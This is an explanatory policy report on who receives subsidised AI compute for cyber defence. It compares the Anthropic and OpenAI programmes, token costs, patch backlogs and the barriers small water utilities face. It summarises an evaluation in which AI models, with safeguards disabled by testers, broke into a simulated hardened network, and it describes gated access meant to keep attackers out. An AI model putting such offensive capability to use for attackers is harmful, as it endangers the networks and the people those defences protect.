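# Compute for cyber defenders: who gets it, and whether it can be allocated independently of the companies that supply it

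## What is compute access, and why subsidise it for defenders?

A cyber defender here means anyone who protects software or networks from people who would break into them, whether a bank's security team or a volunteer who maintains a code library (ready-made code that other programs build in). AI models now do a growing share of this work, such as searching a program's code for flaws or watching a network for signs of an intruder. Running these models takes computing power, or compute, and using the most capable ones also requires permission from the company that built them. A handful of companies control most of the compute and most of these permissions. Since April 2026 they have promised defenders well over a billion dollars in subsidised access, and governments have begun to influence who receives it.

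### Compute, tokens and credits

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by the think tank CSIS (2026), describes computing power as powerful chips and the electricity to run them. A defender can buy the chips, rent time on them from a cloud company, or pay for them indirectly each time a model answers a request. Most defenders who use AI do the last. Suppliers measure this use in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and charge for both the tokens that go into the model and those that come out.

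A model uses compute at two stages. In training, which can take months, a developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with access can then run the finished model, and each run takes very little compute by comparison. Cyber defenders mostly need compute for running models, because models tend to get better at security as they get better at everything else. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws. The ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, and it was strong enough that Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April 2026. A hospital or a software project has little reason to train its own model, but needs to run someone else's repeatedly.

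Most of the cost comes from repetition. At an invented but plausible price of $5 per million tokens, reading a 200,000-line program once costs $10, assuming roughly ten tokens a line. A search for flaws takes much more than one reading, because the model has to pick out places where the code might fail, run tests, investigate anything odd and write a report. Each new version of the program needs another search.

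Suppliers who want to help with that bill usually give usage credits, a prepaid allowance that the recipient can spend only on the issuing company's models or cloud. Credits worth $10,000 will not pay a programmer's wages. Anthropic's commitment to Project Glasswing, the programme through which it gave selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview, had both kinds of support in it. Mosk puts the credits at up to $100 million and the donations to open-source security organisations at $4 million. (Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, much of it kept up by volunteers.)

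### Four things a defender needs

Besides credits, a defender needs permission to use the model, software that connects it to real systems, and people to act on the results.

Permission is a problem because attackers and defenders start with the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", meaning flaws that an attacker can exploit. This request could come from someone planning to repair the code or to break into it. Suppliers therefore train models to refuse plainly malicious requests and monitor the rest automatically, but these precautions also hinder honest security work. In response, suppliers offer gated models, which are models, or versions with fewer refusals, that only approved users can access. OpenAI's scheme relies on verifying users' identities. When Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to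 its programme in June 2026, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) set requirements that each had to meet to join.

There is some evidence on the value of access to gated models. Mosk compared large US technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that could not get it, and found that the first group's published vulnerabilities more than doubled relative to the second's. The excluded firms had other AI models, including capable Chinese ones, so the gap reflects access to Mythos Preview rather than to AI in general. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because Anthropic picked the firms and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

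A language model only takes in text and returns text, so defenders also need software, called a harness, to feed it the right code or network records, let it run tests, and deliver the findings to the place where people work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes a harness that maps a body of code, starts several subordinate agents to scan it, sorts what they find and drafts the reports. Anthropic offered it on request to the security teams of "qualifying customers", so defenders need a second approval to get it.

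Someone then has to fix the flaws. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The shortfall is partly because many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic thinks it missed some unannounced fixes. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked the company to slow down. Large firms, which have staff for this work, seem not to have had this problem. Mosk found that the vendors with access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they were receiving far more of them.

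Suppose a supplier gives $50,000 in credits to a water utility with two employees. The utility writes no software, so it has no code to scan, and its pump controllers run a manufacturer's program that it can neither read nor change. It could use a model to watch its network, but only after someone installs the software that links the two. Even if a contractor did that for free and the model flagged a strange login, neither employee would know whether to ignore it or take the pumps offline. A competent engineer working there for a week without AI would probably make the utility safer than the credits would, by changing the default passwords and disconnecting the controllers from the open internet.

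The example is invented, but cases like it are common. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that some 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and that many of these lack the money, staff or expertise for effective security. It also reports that the Iranian hackers who hit water systems in 12 states in the summer of 2026 exploited a lack of basic precautions.

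In a pilot scheme, the Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit, offered water utilities a basic security course and an optional coach, both free. According to the institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, 113 utilities expressed interest, 72 began and 43 finished. Those that dropped out did not say why. Among the 57 participants who answered a survey, the most common reason they might not act on the training was a lack of security staff (26 participants), followed by a lack of funding (24). Some respondents were their utility's only employee. If a utility that small cannot manage a six-week course, it will not use an allowance of tokens either. The Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association runs with a group of volunteer hackers, supplies people as well as tools. It pays security firms to monitor rural utilities and advise them (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in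 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

### Why the market buys too little defence

Companies usually pay for their own security, so subsidising defenders' compute needs a justification. The economic argument starts from the fact that the organisation under attack is often not the one able to prevent it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that a target may get its antivirus software from one company and its protection against traffic floods from another, while the developers of everything it runs do a good part of its defending when they issue patches. A utility, for example, depends on the manufacturer of its pumps to keep their code secure.

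Suppose 1,000 companies use a software library with a flaw that costs $5,000 to repair, and the repair would spare each company $50 in expected losses. Together the companies would gain $50,000, but none has a reason to pay for the repair alone, because its own gain would be only $50. More generally, if each of *N* users gains *b* from a repair that costs *c*, the repair is worth making whenever *Nb* is greater than *c*, but a user acting alone will make it only if *b* is greater than *c*. Repairs whose cost falls between *b* and *Nb* go undone unless the users organise or an outsider pays. An attacker who spends $5,000 on finding the same flaw, by contrast, can use it against all 1,000 companies and keep the proceeds.

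The argument for subsidising defenders predates today's AI models. In their 2006 survey, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore compared insecure computers to air pollution because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full cost of doing so. They cited the economist Hal Varian's example of a consumer who might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own disk, but not to stop his machine from joining an attack on Microsoft. In *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) compare cybersecurity to vaccination, which governments fund because it also protects people who are not vaccinated. They observe that when a researcher discloses a software flaw, every user of that software benefits.

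Varian also modelled who does the work when security is shared, which bears on where a subsidy should go. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as in testing software for flaws, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others free-ride. Credits for finding flaws can therefore do good if they go to whoever is best at it, even a rich company, provided the company would otherwise have done less. When safety depends on the weakest link, such as the most careless programmer on a project, the party with the least to gain sets the level for everyone, so giving more credits to stronger parties achieves nothing.

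*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) disputes the view that defenders always spend too little. It models a contest in which attacker and defender both invest in AI, and each unit of the defender's investment loses some of its effect as the attacker's AI adapts. When there are many defenders and the attacker picks the most rewarding target, a company that hardens its own network may divert the attacker to another company. Bono argues that companies therefore spend too much on outdoing one another's defences and too little on pooling knowledge about attacks. A warning sign seen on one network helps to catch the same intruder on another, but no single organisation sees enough networks to do this alone. Bono does not derive this result formally, so it is a conjecture, though the mechanism is plausible.

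If Bono is right, the case for subsidy is strong for some defensive work and weak for other work. Repairing a library removes the flaw for every user at once and doesn't divert attackers to other targets. Extra monitoring for a bank that can afford its own is a poor use of credits. The water utility falls in between. Its defences are private, but its customers are the ones who would go without clean water, and they have no say in its security budget. *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security* lists such losses to customers among the reasons organisations, left alone, invest less in security than society would want.

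### Differential access

Attackers and defenders both want capable AI models, so making one cheap for everybody would help both sides. A policy called differential access tries to avoid this. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines it as "a strategy to tilt the cybersecurity balance toward defense" by shaping who can use advanced AI for cyber work. IAPS describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

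*Promote access* suits capabilities that carry little risk. The developer opens the model to everyone, perhaps by publishing its parameters, and encourages defenders to use it. *Manage access* suits capabilities of moderate risk. The developer controls distribution and gives some defenders priority over other users, as OpenAI does with its identity checks. *Deny by default* reserves the most dangerous capabilities for a few selected defenders. The first release of Mythos Preview, to roughly 50 organisations, came close to this. IAPS holds that developers should try to give defenders an advantage even under deny by default.

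Defenders need both restricted access and subsidies. Restricting a model to approved users keeps attackers out, but an approved volunteer still can't afford to use it without a subsidy. If the model is subsidised but not restricted, defenders' costs fall, but any attacker with a credit card can buy it too. In February 2026, OpenAI announced its identity-based scheme and $10 million in credits in the same post. The advantage from restricting access is also temporary. In May 2026, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Defenders who lack the money or staff to use a restricted model before then get nothing from the head start.

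When the company that sells a model combines restricted access with free compute, it decides both who may use the restricted version and whose bill to waive, and it may have commercial reasons to prefer some defenders to others. This raises the questions of whether its choice of recipients is fair to a two-person utility as much as to a bank, and whether anyone else could make that choice, given that the company owns the model and the credits, and often the chips as well.

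## How much compute does defence need, and does it improve security?

Who receives subsidised compute matters only if defenders are short of it. Using AI to find software flaws has turned out to be cheap. Most of the delay comes afterwards, when people have to check the findings, fix the flaws and install the fixes.

### What a search costs

Some of the best-documented figures come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the results, describes it as the largest contest so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems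 together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost of one successful submission, such as a proof that a flaw exists or a patch for it, not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. Several teams could submit the same flaw. Together, the teams spent $359,000 in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real. A single defender might pay less, since it would not search the same code seven times. But the figure excludes the wages of the engineers who built the systems, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The contest also used 2025 models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

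Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000, and other computing for the rest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given every finalist $50,000 in model credits, but the average team used less than $12,000 worth of model time in the final. The teams had also used the credits while building their systems, so their total use was higher.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security controls in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168, for 15.4 hours of work and 73.1 million tokens.

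AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and only some automated protection software defended the network. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A break-in at a well-defended company would probably cost more.

The $168 gives a rough idea of what a defender would pay to have a model test its network, and even a small organisation could afford several tests a year at that price. It is a poor guide to the total cost of defence, because an attacker can stop after finding one way in, while a defender has to close every way in that the test finds, watch the network between tests and test again when something changes.

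### What $50,000 buys

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the list price of the company's current gated model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the model reads ten tokens for each one it writes, ten million input tokens and one million output tokens cost $120. At that rate, $50,000 buys about 4.6 billion tokens, of which 4.2 billion are input.

At ten tokens a line, $50,000 is enough to read 417 million lines of code once. If a proper search reads each line 50 times, which is a guess, $50,000 covers about 8.3 million lines, or some 40 programs of 200,000 lines each. As a rough check, $359,000 covered 54 million lines in the AI Cyber Challenge, which works out to 7.5 million lines for $50,000.

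The calculation probably understates how many tokens the money can buy, because suppliers charge much less for input they have stored from an earlier request. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for rereading stored text, after a charge of at least $10 per million for storing it. If nine in ten input tokens are rereads, $50,000 buys about 10.6 billion tokens. The AISI runs averaged only $2.30 per million tokens, which suggests that they too consisted largely of rereading.

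Prices are also falling. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview in April 2026 (Quartz, 2026), and $10 and $50 for its successor in June. Under the same assumptions, $50,000 would have bought about 1.5 billion tokens at the April price, a third of what it buys now.

Writing patches is also cheap. Franzen reports results from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's patch is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting, so $50,000 would pay for about 7,400 attempts. It scored around 45% at that setting, so more than half of the patches would presumably be unusable, and a programmer would have to work out which ones. Checking all 7,400 at an hour each would take about four years of full-time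 work. The test covers coding in general, so security patches may be harder or easier to write.

More compute does not always improve patches. At its highest effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did at the second-highest setting.

### From a finding to an installed repair

Attackers can still exploit a flaw after a model has found it. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the software's maintainers, write and test a patch, and release it. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the new version.

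Project Glasswing provides the most evidence on whether the flaws defenders find are confirmed and fixed. By May 2026, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in the partners' own software. Nobody outside the programme can tell how many of these the partners have confirmed and fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly, and those repairs do not appear in Anthropic's public record. A few partners have published figures. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

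Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects. By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Human reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real flaws, of which 1,094 were serious. The model's findings were therefore usually real flaws, but their severity was often rated too high. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

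Anthropic keeps a running count of flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
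| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic sent out almost seven new reports for each new patch, so the number of unpatched reported flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of the recent reports will lead to patches in time, but the backlog still supports Anthropic's statement that the limit is now how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to patching them and deploying the patches.

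VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same record. It counts only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. Cornelißen shows that this is too low, because 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 also include flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in finding fault. It has better grounds for questioning Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, about a sixth of the total, and it counts duplicates as genuine.

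Duplicate findings are a growing problem. VulnCheck counted two in early September and 1,670 in early November. The longer a finding waits in a queue, the more likely someone else is to find and repair the same flaw. When that happens, some of the compute used in the search has been wasted.

Maintainers may also be slow because many of the reports are poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Poor reports shift the work of checking from Anthropic to volunteers. The volunteers had often agreed to this. By May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. But disproving reports still leaves maintainers less time for repairs.

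Other projects have put more of their effort into checking findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Cornelißen runs a smaller service that attaches reproducible evidence to each report. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. That figure comes from the service itself, and 120 flaws are far easier to check than 38,000, but the gap between 80% and 12% is wide enough to suggest that checking helps.

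How quickly flaws are fixed also depends on who owns the code. Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers that used a model already on general sale, and within three weeks those customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If that is right, a company with programmers and a weaker model can fix more flaws than a volunteer who receives reports from the strongest model.

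Volunteers have limited time for security work. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid people do most of the security checking and patching for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped work for almost three weeks in September and October 2026 to rest. September was still the team's busiest month so far for published flaws.

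Installing patches takes even longer in some places, and the delay is becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A published patch is such a clue, so users who are slow to install it can be at greater risk after its release than before.

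Many defenders have reasons to patch slowly. Careful administrators test patches first because a faulty update can cause outages, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something even older. Ellis blames slow approvals and annual budgets as well as old machines. More tokens would not replace the airport's computer, but a model might help rewrite the software that ties it to Windows XP.

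### Cheaper models and the head start

Finding flaws in widely used software is a job for a few capable organisations, and they can reasonably use the most expensive model. But every organisation has its own network to watch. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the suppliers' programmes concentrate too much on costly frontier models. They estimate that Mythos, one such model, costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they compare relying heavily on it to shooting down cheap drones with missiles that cost millions.

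Suppose a water utility's network produces ten million tokens of records a day. At Mythos 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, reading them all would cost $29,200 a year, excluding the cost of output. The 25-fold estimate seems to date from when Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, which implies a price of about $1 for the small model. At that price, reading the same records would cost about $3,650 a year. For all 45,000 of America's smallest water systems, the annual total would be $1.3 billion with Mythos 5.2 and about $164 million with the small model. The volume of records is hypothetical, but reading them with Mythos 5.2 would cost about eight times as much at any volume.

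The price cuts since then have narrowed the gap to about eightfold, if small models still cost the same. Cheaper tokens also do not always make a task cheaper. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 for standard input and output, but on the FrontierCode test Opus cost $12.82 a task for roughly the same score that Fable reached for $6.72. The case for small models is therefore strongest for simple, constant work such as sorting alerts, with a stronger model handling the cases they cannot resolve.

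Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also doubt that access to any model is enough on its own. Hospitals and utilities run their systems all day and often can't stop them to install a patch, so they need help deciding which flaws to fix and how to protect the machines they can't patch. The memo recommends that the federal government organise some of this help.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, apply the same reasoning to gated models. They compare restricting a model to a quarantine, which gains time but cures nobody. They argue that this head start is wasted unless someone decides which defenders need help first, turns the model into tools that suit a hospital or a port, and sends engineers to install them. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, lag the best models by about eight months. On that estimate, the head start that began with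 Mythos Preview in April 2026 ends in December.

Ee and Kraprayoon go too far in suggesting that the time is wasted unless the tools reach these organisations. When Mozilla repaired Firefox, a hospital that kept its browsers up to date became safer without using an AI model itself. This indirect protection is probably the greatest benefit of Glasswing so far. But it does little for organisations that cannot install updates or whose main weakness is a default password, and these are mostly the organisations Ee and Kraprayoon are concerned about.

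### When to pay for compute and when to pay for labour

A simple model shows where extra money helps. Let *f*, *v*, *p* and *i* be the number of flaws that defenders can find, verify, patch and install repairs for in a month. The number they close, *s*, cannot exceed the smallest of these:

*s* = min(*f*, *v*, *p*, *i*)

If patching is the slowest step, using more compute to find flaws leaves *s* unchanged. It may even reduce *s*, because maintainers have to read the extra reports. But compute can also speed up the later steps, since models can filter out duplicate reports, reproduce flaws and draft patches.

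A volunteer who has ten hours a month for security and needs two hours to fix each flaw can fix five flaws a month. If the project gets $1,000 in credits and uses them to search for more flaws, the volunteer still fixes five, because there were already more valid reports than the volunteer had time to fix.

Suppose a model drafts the patches at $6.72 each, and half the drafts are good enough to cut the work on a flaw from two hours to one. The average repair then takes an hour and a half, and the volunteer fixes between six and seven flaws a month. The drafts cost about $45 a month, or $27 for each additional repair. A programmer paid $75 an hour to do the same work would cost over $110 per repair, so the first $45 is better spent on compute.

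After that, more credits don't help, because the volunteer has no hours left to review the drafts. At $45 a month, $50,000 would last more than 90 years. The same sum in wages would pay for about 670 hours of work, enough for some 440 repairs. These numbers depend on half the drafts being useful and on bad ones being quick to reject. If the volunteer needed an hour to recognise each bad draft, the drafts would save no time.

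A software company with a full security team, by contrast, can check and patch what it finds, and its customers install the updates. More compute may well lead to more repairs, until its programmers can't keep up.

A two-person water utility needs a week of an engineer's time before it needs tokens. Once someone is available to answer alerts, a small model that monitors the network for a few thousand dollars a year could be good value.

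## Who gets subsidised access today, and does it reach small organisations?

Anthropic and OpenAI run the largest programmes of subsidised access for defenders. Anthropic has concentrated on large companies and on organisations whose software many others depend on. OpenAI has promised ten times as much and names small organisations among its priorities, but it has not published who has used the credits or how much they have used. Small organisations can apply for several of these offers, but they face more obstacles than large ones, and most of the help that reaches them will probably come through another organisation's staff or security product.

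### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 named partners besides itself. Ten were large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the other was the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of these organisations and later participants share up to $100 million in credits. Another $4 million, about 4% of the total, is in donations, the only part that can pay wages.

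The 150 or so organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries, and some worked in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A water system that serves 3,300 people is far too small to fit that description, but a company that makes pump controllers for thousands of utilities might fit it. Many of the new partners were vendors of this general kind.

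Choosing partners this way makes sense when few organisations can get access to the model. But a small utility benefits only if its suppliers are among the partners and it installs their updates. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The 200 or so partners are at most one in a thousand of those. If they shared the full $100 million equally, each would get $500,000.

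A separate offer, Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Program*, gives individual open-source contributors six free months of Claude Ultra, a subscription to the company's models. A maintainer qualifies if 500 code repositories or 100 packages depend on their work, or if people download it 200,000 times a month. Contributors can also qualify in other ways, such as by having 100 changes accepted into other people's projects in the past year.

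These thresholds suit libraries better than finished programs. Billing software that a volunteer maintains for 60 rural utilities would have few downloads and perhaps no dependent packages. Anthropic invites people who fall short to apply anyway if they maintain something "the ecosystem quietly depends on", so the volunteer might still get an account. The offer is a thank-you for open-source work in general, and recipients don't have to use it for security.

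### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started in 2023 with a $1 million fund for defensive security projects. It awarded grants in multiples of $10,000, as credits, cash or an equivalent, so it could make at most 100 grants. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reports more than 600 applications in the first year, so at least five in six could not be funded. The eight recipients it describes were five university laboratories, two companies and one independent trainer. As expected for a fund meant for new research and tools, none of the eight was a utility or a hospital.

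OpenAI's next offer, in February 2026, was the $10 million in credits. It launched Daybreak, its suite of security tools and gated models, in May, according to *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026). In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue lets approved users run some of OpenAI's general models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models built for security work and is open only to approved organisations.

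The $1 billion pledge followed in September. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems and electric grid operators, followed by state and local governments, community and regional banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources. The programme began in the United States, and OpenAI said it would expand to partner countries within weeks. OpenAI wants recipients to use the whole sum within six months, by early March 2027.

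OpenAI is inconsistent about what the $1 billion covers. The announcement's summary includes training, technical support and partnerships in the sum, but a later passage describes all of it as subsidised access to Daybreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* treats it as credit against OpenAI's own products, which a utility could not use to pay an engineer.

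A week later OpenAI announced a discount that may matter more to a small town. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), federal, state, local and tribal governments pay half price for usage from October 2026 to the end of 2028, and no monthly licence fee. OpenAI will also approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price. Daybreak Red requires a separate request and costs the full commercial rate. A town has to pay, but it knows in advance that it qualifies and has more than two years to learn to use the model.

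The table compares these programmes with OpenAI's newest offer, which it makes through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

| Programme | Amount | Form | Who can get it | Expiry | Who decides | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants (2023) | $1 million | Credits or cash, in multiples of $10,000 | Defensive security projects | None stated | OpenAI | Number of applications, some recipients |
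| Project Glasswing (April 2026) | Up to $100 million, plus $4 million | Credits, plus donations | About 200 selected organisations; donations go to open-source security bodies | End of the model's preview period | Anthropic | Launch partners, totals of flaws found |
| Claude for Open Source | No total stated | Free accounts | Maintainers and contributors above set thresholds, with exceptions | Six months | Anthropic | Thresholds |
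| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (September 2026) | $1 billion | Credits, possibly also training and support | Essential services, governments, banks, non-profits, maintainers | Target of six months | OpenAI | Priority groups |
| OpenAI government discount (October 2026) | No total stated | Half-price usage | Governments at every level | 31 December 2028 | OpenAI, by verifying the applicant | Prices and terms |
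| OpenAI credits on AWS (December 2026) | Up to $25 million | $50,000 in credits each | AWS customers in essential services | 31 March 2027 | OpenAI approves use of the models | Amount and deadline |

### The December 2026 offer through AWS

Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that OpenAI pays for the credits in the AWS offer it announced on 1 December. Recipients can spend them only on qualifying Daybreak models, which they run through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models.

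$25 million in credits is enough for 500 organisations at $50,000 each. The Cyber Readiness Institute counts 156,000 public water systems in the United States, more than 97% of which serve fewer than 10,000 customers. If all the credits went to water systems, about one in 312 would receive them. If they went only to the roughly 45,000 systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, about one in 90 would. But water systems will have to compete for the credits with power companies, banks and other essential services.

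The grant is also too large for a small organisation. At the median cost of $168 in the UK AI Security Institute's test, $50,000 pays for almost 300 test attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra, or two or three a day between the announcement and the deadline. A utility with two employees could not deal with the results of one test attack a week, although a software company with millions of lines of code to search could easily use the full amount.

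Suppose a utility waits four weeks for approval and needs another four to find a contractor who can connect the model to its network. That leaves nine of the 17 weeks. If the utility spends $80 a day on having a strong model read its network records, as in the earlier example with Mythos 5.2, it will have used about $5,000 when the credits expire and will lose the other $45,000. A $5,000 grant that lasted a year would suit it better, because it would pay for a year of monitoring by a small model. With grants of that size, the same $25 million would reach 5,000 organisations.

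OpenAI seems to have had larger customers in mind. OpenAI (2026) presents the partnership as help for "enterprises", and the customer it describes as already using its cyber models on Bedrock is JPMorgan Chase. TechRepublic's *AWS and OpenAI Offer $50,000 in AI Cybersecurity Credits* (2026) warns that the credits will not cover all the costs of trying out AI. The remaining costs are small for a bank with a security team, but the utility would also have to pay the contractor.

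Google, Microsoft and AWS also take part in Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in which 13 companies help small water utilities in Texas find and fix weaknesses, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). A state agency, the Texas Cyber Command, oversees the work. Microsoft also sponsored the Cyber Readiness Institute's free course for water utilities, and Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) promotes the results as a case for practical help. Both schemes come closer than credits to providing what small utilities lack, but the pilot covers only Texas and only 43 utilities finished the course.

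### Applying for access

A small organisation has to hear of an offer, prove its identity, have the right cloud account, meet the supplier's security requirements, find people to do the work and pay for the model once the credits end. If 80% of the organisations that reached each step got past it, 26% would get past all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% is made up for illustration, but the Cyber Readiness Institute's course had only two steps, and 62% of the interested utilities either did not start or did not finish, even though the course did not require a gated model or a cloud account.

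Suppliers tend to announce their offers to people who already work in security. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the $1 billion pledge at the company's headquarters to an audience of 300 security leaders. OpenAI announced the AWS credits at Amazon's annual cloud conference. A utility with no security staff is unlikely to send anyone to either event.

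OpenAI has also held meetings for utilities. The second drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and OpenAI says they together serve more than half of the US population. Help Net Security points out that this figure describes who attended a meeting. It also doesn't measure small utilities' participation well, because a power company with five million customers adds as much to the total as about 1,500 water systems with 3,300 customers each.

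An organisation that does hear of Daybreak must have one of its administrators apply for access. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned work. Among other things, it considers how far the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A security vendor with thousands of customers can make a stronger case on that criterion than a utility with two employees.

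Getting access does not guarantee credits. OpenAI warns on its form for subsidised access, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding or a particular timeline. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published detailed criteria for judging independent open-source projects. Volunteers therefore cannot tell in advance whether applying is worth their time.

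Government bodies have an easier route, because OpenAI approves all of them for Daybreak Blue once it has verified them. This could help many small water systems, since towns often own them. A utility owned by its customers or private investors would probably have to use the ordinary form.

The need for a cloud account also favours applicants that already have one. A company that runs its software on AWS already has its code and records there, and has staff who know how to control access to them. A utility that keeps its records on a computer in the pump house would have to open an account, learn to secure it and set up a way to send the records there before it could spend any of the $50,000 on monitoring.

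Every Glasswing partner must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access. To use GPT-6 Cyber, one of OpenAI's specialised models, an organisation needs approval for Daybreak Red, a second approval for the model and a verified security set-up. It must also connect from an approved internet address. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions, so a volunteer who maintains a software library alone would usually be limited to Daybreak Blue.

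These requirements make sense because attackers who broke into a poorly protected utility could use its account to attack others with a model they could not otherwise get. But the requirements also mean that the organisations with the weakest security get weaker tools or none. Users of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra they get the same safeguards as the general public unless their organisation also has Red.

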